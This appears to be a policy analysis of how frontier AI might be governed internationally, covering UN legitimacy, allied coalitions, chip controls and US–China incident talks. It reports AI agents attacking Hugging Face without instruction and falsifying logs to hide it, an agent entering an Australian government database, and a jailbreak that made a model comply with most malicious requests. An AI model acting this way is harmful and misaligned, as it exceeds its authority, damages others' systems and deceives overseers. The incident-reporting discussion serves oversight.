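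These cases show that excluded governments complain and look for another forum, which is not quite the same as disobeying, and outsiders sometimes obey. Sargent and colleagues point out that American companies have to comply with the European Union's data protection law, although no American voted for it. Europe can insist because those companies want to do business there. Willing acceptance matters most where nobody has that kind of leverage, and very few governments have it over the United States or China on frontier AI.

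The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane give an influential account of willing acceptance in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They distinguish an institution that people believe has the right to rule from one that really has it. An institution with that right is morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and those subject to its rules have a reason to comply even when they dislike a particular decision. The standard has to be lower than perfect justice because governments that disagree about the ideal institution still need one they can all support.

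Buchanan and Keohane look for several qualities:

- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the most basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that states could not get without it, and no feasible alternative is clearly better.
- Its conduct matches its own procedures and stated goals.
- Outsiders can get enough reliable information to judge it and to challenge the terms on which it is accountable.

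Buchanan and Keohane's standard does not require universal membership. A group of allies could meet it if they made AI safer and answered their critics abroad, and a UN body could fail it if it achieved little or protected abusive governments. But allies who gave outsiders no information and no way to challenge decisions would have a weak claim to govern them. The standard therefore supports an open institution more clearly than one with 193 members.

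### What the public will accept

Surveys can test whether people accept an institution. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) found that Americans had only low to moderate trust in governments, companies and other bodies to manage AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries.

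Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they promoted safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed the rules, and whether the rules applied nationally or internationally. The randomization let the researchers estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a proposal. The table gives those changes in percentage points.

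| Country | International instead of national | Safety instead of innovation |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +7.0 | +14.2 |
| India | +5.4 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| Brazil | +4.6 | +9.3 |
| Germany | +4.2 | +21.0 |
| United Kingdom | +3.4 | +22.2 |
| United States | +0.4 (not significant) | +16.8 |
| China | −4.0 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| All seven | +2.9 | +12.5 |

Respondents cared roughly four times as much about the purpose of the rules as about the level at which they applied. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. That preference was absent in the two countries whose agreement matters most for frontier AI. Chinese respondents even preferred national rules, although their government supports the United Nations. The two positions are compatible if Beijing wants a UN process that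 leaves most regulation to national governments.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not mention the United Nations or a group of allies in the proposals, so someone who chose international regulation might have been picturing a treaty among ten democracies. The estimates for India and South Africa are also less precise, because the researchers had to weight the few less educated respondents heavily.

The RAND researchers came somewhat closer to asking about institutions. In March and April 2025, Sargent and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of the people who chose a substantive option picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. For each additional point people gave the importance of monitoring on a ten-point scale, their odds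 of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher. People who placed more value on American leadership in AI were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership. But such a partnership could again be a group of allies, and trusting a body to operate AI systems is different from trusting it to regulate them.

Studies of other institutions suggest that people care about who dominates them. *At What Cost?*, Brutger's survey experiment on Americans, found that liberals disliked US dominance of international organizations because it made the organizations seem less fair. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, an experiment in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, found wide support for at least maintaining the UN's authority over its members. None of these studies had people choose between the United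 Nations and a group of allies to govern AI. The evidence supports a modest public preference for cooperation in most countries, but gives little indication of which kind people prefer.

### Limits in exchange for benefits

Many developing countries worry more about having too little AI than too much. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes their choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, which users can download and run themselves. If safety rules restricted open-weight models, a poorer country could lose its cheapest access to AI. Its government might reasonably suspect that the leading countries were protecting their lead.

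The Advisory Body therefore recommended a global fund and a network for developing skills, alongside its scientific panel and policy dialogue. Guterres has proposed a fund with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung reports that the hosts' final declaration in Barbados named no donors. Until someone provides the money, poorer countries are being offered future help in return for accepting rules now.

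How much help these countries would need depends on what the rules restrict. A ban on training certain frontier models would not hurt most of them in the short term, since they were not going to train any. Restrictions on buying, adapting or using AI would hurt them more. The survey results are also a reason not to treat these countries as a bloc. South Africans strongly preferred safety to innovation, while Indians had a much weaker preference.

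Rich countries could also provide computing power and training through ordinary aid programs, or through WAICO. The United Nations adds a place where poorer countries can negotiate the terms together. But a successful fund would give more countries the means to build capable systems, so any safety regime would have more places to monitor.

### Governments that do not answer to their people

The argument from cross-border harm is about people, but seats at the United Nations go to governments. If a government does not allow free elections, its vote may be very weak evidence of what its people would accept. Buchanan and Keohane therefore ask for the consent of democratic states and do not treat the agreement of states in general as enough.

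A universal institution does not have to give every state an equal vote. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists several alternatives from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes. States can have different numbers of votes, important decisions can require more than a simple majority, and groups of similar states can meet in separate chambers that must each approve a measure.

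Weighted voting would not necessarily favor democracies. Allocating votes by population would give India and China the largest shares, and allocating them by computing power would give the United States about three-quarters of the total and China most of the rest. Separate chambers for countries that build frontier AI and countries that don't would protect both groups, but would also give each a veto over the other.

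An allied group has a similar problem. The ten countries that backed safety testing at Bletchley did not include Brazil or South Africa, both of which Lundgren and Tallberg classify as democracies. Anyone who excludes countries because their governments are unaccountable should want to include those two. The objection to including unaccountable governments is also much weaker for work on which governments do not vote, such as independent experts' assessments of evidence. It is stronger when a body writes binding rules, especially on surveillance or speech, where an authoritarian majority could do real damage.

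### Countries with no frontier AI to govern

More than a hundred governments have no companies that can build the AI systems being regulated, but they still have to decide which ones their hospitals, banks and police may use, and what to do when one fails. Chatham House suggests that a UN process could help them agree on shared terminology, comparable risk categories, incident reports that other countries can use, and tests in several languages. This would also help developers in smaller countries, who could show that they met several sets of rules without paying for a new certificate each time.

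The UN process would not constrain the leading developers very much, and Chatham House says it cannot bind the United States or China. If the other 191 members agreed to limit the training of frontier models and those two refused, most of that training would probably fall outside the agreement.

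## The case for agreeing among allies first

An agreement among the United States and its allies would cover most of the world's frontier AI, even though it would leave out most countries. The United States has a large share of the world's AI computing capacity, and the European Union would add about 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The allies would not have to wait for 193 governments, or for China, to agree, so supporters think this is the fastest way to get demanding safety rules. They also expect the rules to spread, because other countries will want what the members can supply.

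### How the rules would spread

Governments that already trust one another would begin by sharing test results and secrets. Information about dangerous AI can itself be dangerous, because a report that a model can break into a hospital's computers may have to explain how. Britain and the United States already exchange intelligence, so Britain could pass such a report to Washington more easily than to a body in which every government has a seat.

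The same governments would then agree on standards. Governments with similar attitudes to risk have fewer disputes to settle, and a small group can rewrite a test quickly when models improve.

Next, the members would reserve some benefit for countries and companies that meet the standards. Access to their markets would influence developers who want customers there. Access to advanced chips would influence anyone who wants to train or run their own systems, and access to the best models would matter to countries that only want to use AI. An outsider would probably join once the benefit was worth more to it than the money and freedom it had to give up. (Economists have modelled bargains of this kind, and some older treaties relied on them.)

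Chips are probably the strongest inducement because so few places can make them. In its paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, credits companies in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands with the technology behind the most advanced chips. An allied group could include Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations. The United States has already formed a supply-chain group, Pax Silica, with some of its partners. Chinese companies are short of computing power. *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business who said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were "the most severe problem".

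The inducement would be weaker for a country that had another supplier. Developing countries can already download open-weight Chinese models, and a government satisfied with those has little reason to accept the coalition's conditions. The members therefore have to stay well ahead in whatever they offer, which is one reason safety and competition are hard to separate in these proposals.

### From a club of democracies to a slower frontier

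Jared Cohen, who then ran Google's Jigsaw unit, and Richard Fontaine, the head of the Center for a New American Security, proposed an early version in "Uniting the Techno-Democracies", a 2020 article in Foreign Affairs. Their "T-12" would consist of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Cohen and Fontaine wanted these countries to coordinate on technology in general, including telecommunications and supply chains, and were not mainly concerned with catastrophes from AI. Later proposals have kept the idea of a small group of technologically advanced democracies.

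Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the idea to frontier AI in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Under what he called an "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually, even the adversaries would be better off if they gave up competing and accepted the same bargain. Access to the benefits would depend more on political support than on making AI safer.

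*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June 2026, gives safety rules a larger place in its version of the coalition. Members would share chips freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their rules on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so that companies would face compatible standards and regulators could learn from one another. For the United States, he proposes requiring tests by independent evaluators and giving the government power to block dangerous models. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit countries that are less naturally aligned but willing to meet its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally every country would eventually join.

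But those standards cover more than safety. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties, so a government could pass every test for biological weapons and still not qualify.

The biggest change came in September. In 2024 Amodei had wanted the democracies to develop AI quickly, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He argued this because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that every frontier company let outside evaluators work inside it, and that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to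 coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says the steps need not happen strictly in order, so China could negotiate limits without first joining a coalition or giving up the competition, an option the 2024 essay had not offered.

Amodei still supports most of the rest of the entente strategy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he opposes a slowdown by American companies alone and wants to keep chip restrictions. He thinks widening the American lead over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate. The talks would start with narrow subjects, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and might later reach a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

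This timetable is hard to reconcile with his warning. Amodei worries that a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, long before a wider lead would affect negotiations. The lead may also be too short for his plan. Anthropic hopes for one of 12 to 24 months, and Amodei wants to gain an extra year or two for safety work. If the democracies slowed down by that much while China did not, they would lose most or all of their lead. His plan works only if China slows down as well, or if the chip controls hold it back by about the same amount.

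CNAS (2025) recommends working with allies to strengthen export controls, and forming technology partnerships to draw "swing states" closer to the United States. The partnerships would reward countries for aligning with Washington rather than for meeting a safety standard. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), a group that includes former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, write about a "coalition defense" against threats from AI. A proposal in the Korea Times would have middle powers pool their resources. These countries want a say in the standards but lack the computing power to build rival frontier models. They could presumably begin without the United States.

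Agreement among these authors is weaker evidence than it looks because they did not reach their views entirely independently. Amodei thanks Fontaine and two of Zelikow's co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, for comments on his June essay, though commenting on it does not mean they endorsed it. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai have examined the commercial interests behind Anthropic's policy positions. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that chip controls would hold back, so its factual claims about them need checking, though the controls could still be good policy.

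### Standards from the safety institutes

Allies could write safety standards together without withholding anything from anyone else. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups in which the institutes could do this work. Fort uses her own judgment to rate each group's responsiveness (how quickly it could write and revise standards), legitimacy and technical expertise.

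| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them |
| The members of the main international standards committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting what happens inside a model |

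The committee in the last row belongs to ISO and the IEC, two independent organizations of national standards bodies. The committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers in August 2024. ISO typically revises its standards every five years, which is too slow for tests of frontier models.

Fort thinks the Seoul signatories are best placed to agree on thresholds and tests because they have similar values and their AI safety institutes (AISIs) have the technical staff. They could later submit their standards to the ISO and IEC committee. Most of the institutes would first need wider mandates and more people. She expects some countries to resist standards written by a group of mostly rich countries, but others to copy them. She calls this copying "the AISI effect", after the Brussels effect, the spread of European Union rules to companies and countries outside the EU.

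Adding China would make the group slower but give its standards more legitimacy. Fort suggests that this larger group work on procedures, such as incident plans, which could build trust and establish a minimum level of safety in the United States and China. Incident plans are a sensible choice because the two governments could agree on them without revealing much about their best models. Fort acknowledges that China may not want to join a forum made up mostly of countries aligned with the United States. In that case, the American institute could meet one-on-one with a Chinese counterpart.

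She sees the groups as compatible, since the same institutes could contribute to all of them. Her proposal is also much less confrontational than Amodei's. The AISI effect depends on outsiders deciding that a standard is worth copying, whereas his coalition would put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage. Because copying is voluntary, China would have no new grievance, but the allies would lack leverage over any government that decided against it.

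### Three reasons for leaving China out

Supporters of agreeing among allies first often combine three reasons for excluding China: the allies share values, need to protect sensitive information, and want to stay ahead of China. One way to separate these reasons is to ask which would still apply if China made safety commitments that other countries could verify.

Shared values matter to standards because governments disagree about what makes an AI system safe. According to Fort, the Chinese institute that works on domestic AI standards covers "content security", which in China includes control over political speech. A joint standard on that subject could require developers to censor. A limit on how much a model may help someone build a biological weapon doesn't raise this problem. If China credibly accepted such a limit, different values would be a poor reason to exclude it from that agreement,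 though they would still justify excluding it from a coalition for civil liberties, because China could honour every safety commitment and still use AI for surveillance. The existing group is also only fairly loosely "like-minded", since it includes Singapore, which one party has governed since 1959.

The need to protect sensitive information would mostly remain. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and says that Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A list of those bugs would have been very useful to an attacker before the developers fixed them. A government that tested its own models conscientiously could still use such a list for espionage. But this is a reason to restrict particular information, and the allies could agree on a threshold with China while keeping the detailed test results to themselves.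 It may also be a reason to withhold some results from allies, since each additional recipient could leak them.

The wish to keep a lead is harder to assess because Anthropic has two arguments for it. Its safety argument is that if Chinese developers are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese developers are careful enough. It reports that only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When a US government center used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. If China credibly committed to test its models and withhold dangerous ones, much of the safety argument would disappear.

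Anthropic also argues that democracies should stay ahead in AI, because it expects the technology to shape the military balance and make repression easier. This concern would remain even if Chinese models were safe, so no safety commitment could resolve it.

A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the chip controls are meant to promote safety or preserve military advantage. If the purpose is safety, China has something to gain by making commitments. If it is military advantage, China would remain excluded even after making them, so the promise of access would give it no reason to cooperate. Supporters could reply, correctly, that China might still want a safety agreement for its own protection. But then the promise of access, which is central to the allied-first approach, would not be what motivates China, the country whose cooperation matters most.

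### Whether containment would make China race

A coalition that tries to keep China behind might lead it to move faster and take more risks. The physicist Max Tegmark made this objection to Amodei's entente in a 2024 essay, "The Hopium Wars". He argued that if the West raced to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, China would too, and both would cut corners on safety. He called this a "suicide race" because nobody knew how to control such a system. The country that built it first could lose control of it, and everyone would suffer, including that country. He thought the United States and China should each stop their own companies from building AI they couldn't control, for their own protection, while continuing to develop more limited AI tools. They could then press other countries to do the same.

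Amodei has since accepted much of what Tegmark said about control. He now thinks developers are moving too fast to make their systems safe, and that even the leading companies should slow down. He still thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. His answer on how China would respond to being held back is less complete.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how Beijing would react if Washington gained an overwhelming advantage. Beijing's reaction to the September essay was not promising. The state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the essay as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

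One reply to Tegmark is that China was already racing. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national fund for chipmaking years before the United States restricted chip exports, so ending the controls would not end the competition. Another reply is that China may be unable to go much faster, even if it wants to. Feith (2026), testimony to the US Senate, argues that compute is likely to be the decisive factor in the competition and that the allies have far more of it. Anthropic cites an estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have only 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia makes, falling to 2% in 2027.

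These are good replies to the claim that chip controls would speed up China's largest training runs, but they are weaker on safety, because a government short of chips can compete in other ways. It can steal models or smuggle chips, and its companies can spend less of their scarce computing power on safety tests. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have already stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the controls and through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. But there is little evidence on whether Chinese developers would be more careful if the controls ended, so the racing objection is also partly a guess.

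The objection is strongest against the 2024 entente, which explicitly aims for military superiority. It is much weaker against Fort's group of safety institutes, which would not deny China anything it has now. Amodei's 2026 plan falls between the two.

In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it a grave danger. He would rather emphasize what both sides stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in Cold War talks on limiting nuclear arms. He also cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperation against common threats, though he notes that it did not examine political leaders. More tactful language would have very little downside, but Beijing would probably still judge the coalition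 mainly by what it did with the chips.

### Whether the allies would stay together

The approach also requires the allies to stay aligned with Washington. They split over the Paris statement in 2025, and they have not always chosen the policies they are supposed to carry out. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Washington imposed the first broad American chip controls, in October 2022, on its own and applied them to business outside the United States. Allied companies lose sales when they comply. Since Amodei would leave every member with full authority over its own affairs, a government could stop enforcing the controls if it wanted those sales enough. If the Netherlands did so, the coalition would lose much of its leverage, because the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines is based there.

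The United States might also be the member that leaves. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". If the United States refused a strict standard, its allies could still adopt it, but they would then govern very little frontier AI. According to The Korea Times, countries outside the United States and China together have only about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity.

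Supporters can fairly answer that the allies do not have to agree on everything. Safety institutes can share testing methods while their governments argue about tariffs. American companies could also agree on standards before their government does. The Indian Express quotes Amodei urging them to do so while legislation is pending, though he admits that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

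Allies with large markets would also keep the leverage of controlling access to those markets, whatever the US government thought. This would work for products, but it would not reach a company that trained a dangerous model in the United States and used it only inside its own laboratories.

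## The US refusal of global governance and the case for a US–China agreement first

The US government has direct authority over what American companies do in their laboratories, and it does not want to share that authority with an international body. It has objected to AI governance by both the United Nations and the G20, a group of large economies. But it is willing to talk to China, and some people who want much stronger rules think those talks are the right place to start.

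### The Security Council debate of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

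Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that his government's main responsibility was to ensure that advances in "superintelligence" benefit Americans and protect their liberty. The word usually means AI far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. According to dpa-AFX, Kratsios agreed that the technology was advancing rapidly but said this was no reason to pause it or create new global governance structures. He supported diplomacy on AI as long as it did not "drift towards global governance".

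China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly. He also criticized countries that form an "us-versus-them clique" and force others to use their technology instead of China's. He said this holds back smaller nations and endangers global security, because it fragments technical standards and makes systems incompatible. In his view, AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

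Kratsios was mostly arguing about who may restrict AI, while Fu was mostly arguing about who may obtain it. The United States could sell its best chips to everyone and still refuse global rules. Fu comes closest to answering Kratsios on standards, because one bloc's test results are of little use to a bloc that tests models differently. But countries can agree on voluntary technical standards without giving anyone power over the United States.

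### The reasons for the American position

Kratsios's argument is strongest on accountability. American voters can remove their own government if they dislike its AI policy, but they can't remove the governments of the other 192 members of the United Nations. Because so much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, a global body for frontier AI would mostly regulate American companies, while governments that had given up very little would hold nearly all the votes.

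A supporter could add that the United States does not need a treaty to regulate its own companies, because Congress can pass a law and amend it as models improve without other countries' agreement. A treaty would mainly be useful if it also constrained China, and then someone would have to verify that Chinese laboratories were following it. If verification were weak, American companies would probably still comply, because American courts would enforce the rules, but their Chinese competitors might not.

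Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's relations with China, gives another reason. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says American labs must keep their technological lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. If he is right, an international limit that slowed the leading companies could make other countries less safe too.

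These are good reasons for the United States to be careful about what it signs, but they do not justify refusing every international rule. Australians cannot vote in American elections either, and an American company's agent got into their government's database. A principle of national sovereignty should protect Australia too. Bessent's argument has a similar gap, because a longer lead over China would not stop American companies' agents from breaking into other people's systems.

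National law can replace a treaty only if the government is willing to use it. At his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His position is not entirely consistent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him in November opposing "any form of globalist regulation" but also saying of AI that "we have to watch it". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he told Fox News both he and Xi want regulations. He may mean that each country should regulate its own companies.

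### What other countries can do without Washington

The United States can veto any binding decision of the Security Council, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. The General Assembly can pass a resolution over American objections, but it cannot make American companies obey. The United Nations can therefore convene talks, assess evidence and write standards without American consent, but the US government could ignore those standards. Inspectors could enter an American laboratory only with the government's permission.

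Kratsios's worry about "drift" could make even the modest tasks harder. A panel that assesses evidence might later start recommending standards, and then someone might propose inspectors to check compliance. A narrow mandate that members could widen only by unanimous agreement might reassure Washington, but it would leave the body slow to deal with new risks.

A British proposal may be the next test of how much global AI governance the United States will accept. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20's leaders to agree on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. He would need approval from both the United States and China, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("'Coalition of the Willing' on AI"), which relays reporting by Politico. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions said the approach would have to be almost a "coalition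 of the willing", which suggests that some people involved already doubt that everyone will agree. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

The case for starting with the United States and China is that either could defeat a limit on frontier AI by ignoring it. Two governments also have fewer positions to reconcile than the UN's 193 member states, and each can make its restraint conditional on the other's. Max Tegmark proposes a similar order, in which the two countries first restrain their own companies.

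The US and China also have an urgent reason to talk, since either government could mistake an accident for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as calling a hotline "a step in the right direction".

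The two governments discussed AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. Stan reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

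Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical on substance. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" and called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council kept "AI" and called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026".

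The difference in names probably matters little while Washington uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But a later administration could read the term more narrowly and decide that an accident with an ordinary model did not count. The larger problem is that the White House did not define an incident.

### What happened in November

Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He had also suggested that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These are sensible subjects for rivals because neither government gains if a terrorist group gets help with a biological weapon.

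Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their countries' relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

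The most specific result was Bessent's statement to CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted people involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An Algorithm Must Not Decide on Life and Death"). Bessent was describing a broader version of what Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024, that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

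It is hard to tell how much broader the agreement is, because Bessent described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would let a commander approve an operation once and leave AI to choose every target after that. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

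The AI dialogue was due to resume on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China–US AI Dialogue Takes the Stage"), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether that session took place or what it produced.

Three days before it was due, Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What Should the China–US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?"), proposed that the two governments discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This would go further than Bessent's exchange of best practices, because a company can hear about a good test and decide not to run it. It would also move the talks from responding to accidents to preventing them.

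### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agents accidentally break into a Chinese hospital's network and shut the hospital down. A phone line between the two capitals would help only if somebody in Washington knew what had happened and could explain it convincingly.

1. **The company has to notice.** This may be difficult. The nearly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, a US government-funded broadcaster. A company therefore needs records that its agents cannot change.

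2. **The company has to tell its government.** Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. A company that expects lawsuits or bad publicity might otherwise keep quiet. The Trump administration would therefore have to impose a duty on American companies to make its own diplomatic channel work.

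3. **Officials have to decide whether to warn the other country.** Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warnings but many more of them, and officials might stop paying attention. Under Chan's, a warning might arrive after the hospital had already closed.

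4. **Technical staff have to exchange useful information.** They would need to explain which systems the agents had entered, how to recognize them and whether the company had stopped them. Triolo thinks the staff could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

5. **The most dangerous cases have to reach the leaders.** Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would send a warning to them quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

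The two thresholds could work together, with technical staff exchanging notices about most unauthorized access and senior officials hearing only about serious harm. The governments would still have to decide whether a stolen model or an AI-driven market crash meets either threshold.

The hardest part may be getting the other side to believe the warning. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could also call it an accident. American officials would need to provide facts that Beijing could check, such as where the intrusion came from, but those facts might reveal weaknesses in American systems. Triolo says how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking", which would help because officials are more likely to trust a warning from people they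 already know.

Such habits can break down when the two countries need them most. In August 2022, Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore it, but they then made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defense officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss new crisis communications.

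The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week. The leaders still discussed AI in Shenzhen, but a worse trade dispute could interrupt the work on incidents. Allowing separate technical staff to keep talking during such disputes would reduce this risk.

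### Whether an agreement between two countries is enough

A US–China deal would leave out nearly everyone who could be harmed. If an American AI agent broke into an Australian database, the Australian government would get no warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing. Other countries would also have no say over what counts as an incident. They care about AI, since 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 general debate mentioned it, compared with five in 2022. If the two governments negotiate alone, they could also agree on tests that suit their own companies. Fu's complaint about a game for rich countries would then apply to China too.

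A wider agreement on frontier AI cannot work without the United States and China. This is the usual reason given for starting with them, but the two could also agree inside a larger negotiation. A better reason is that they may share information about accidents with each other that they would not give to 193 governments, and may reach a deal sooner.

There is little evidence yet that the US and China will reach a substantial agreement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. He says China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would begin with a conversation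 about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

If McGuire and Chan are right, other countries should not wait for the United States and China to agree on the essentials. They could set up their own incident reporting now and ask to join a common warning system later. The two governments could make this easier by publishing their definition of an incident and the format for warnings, while keeping the details of particular cases private.

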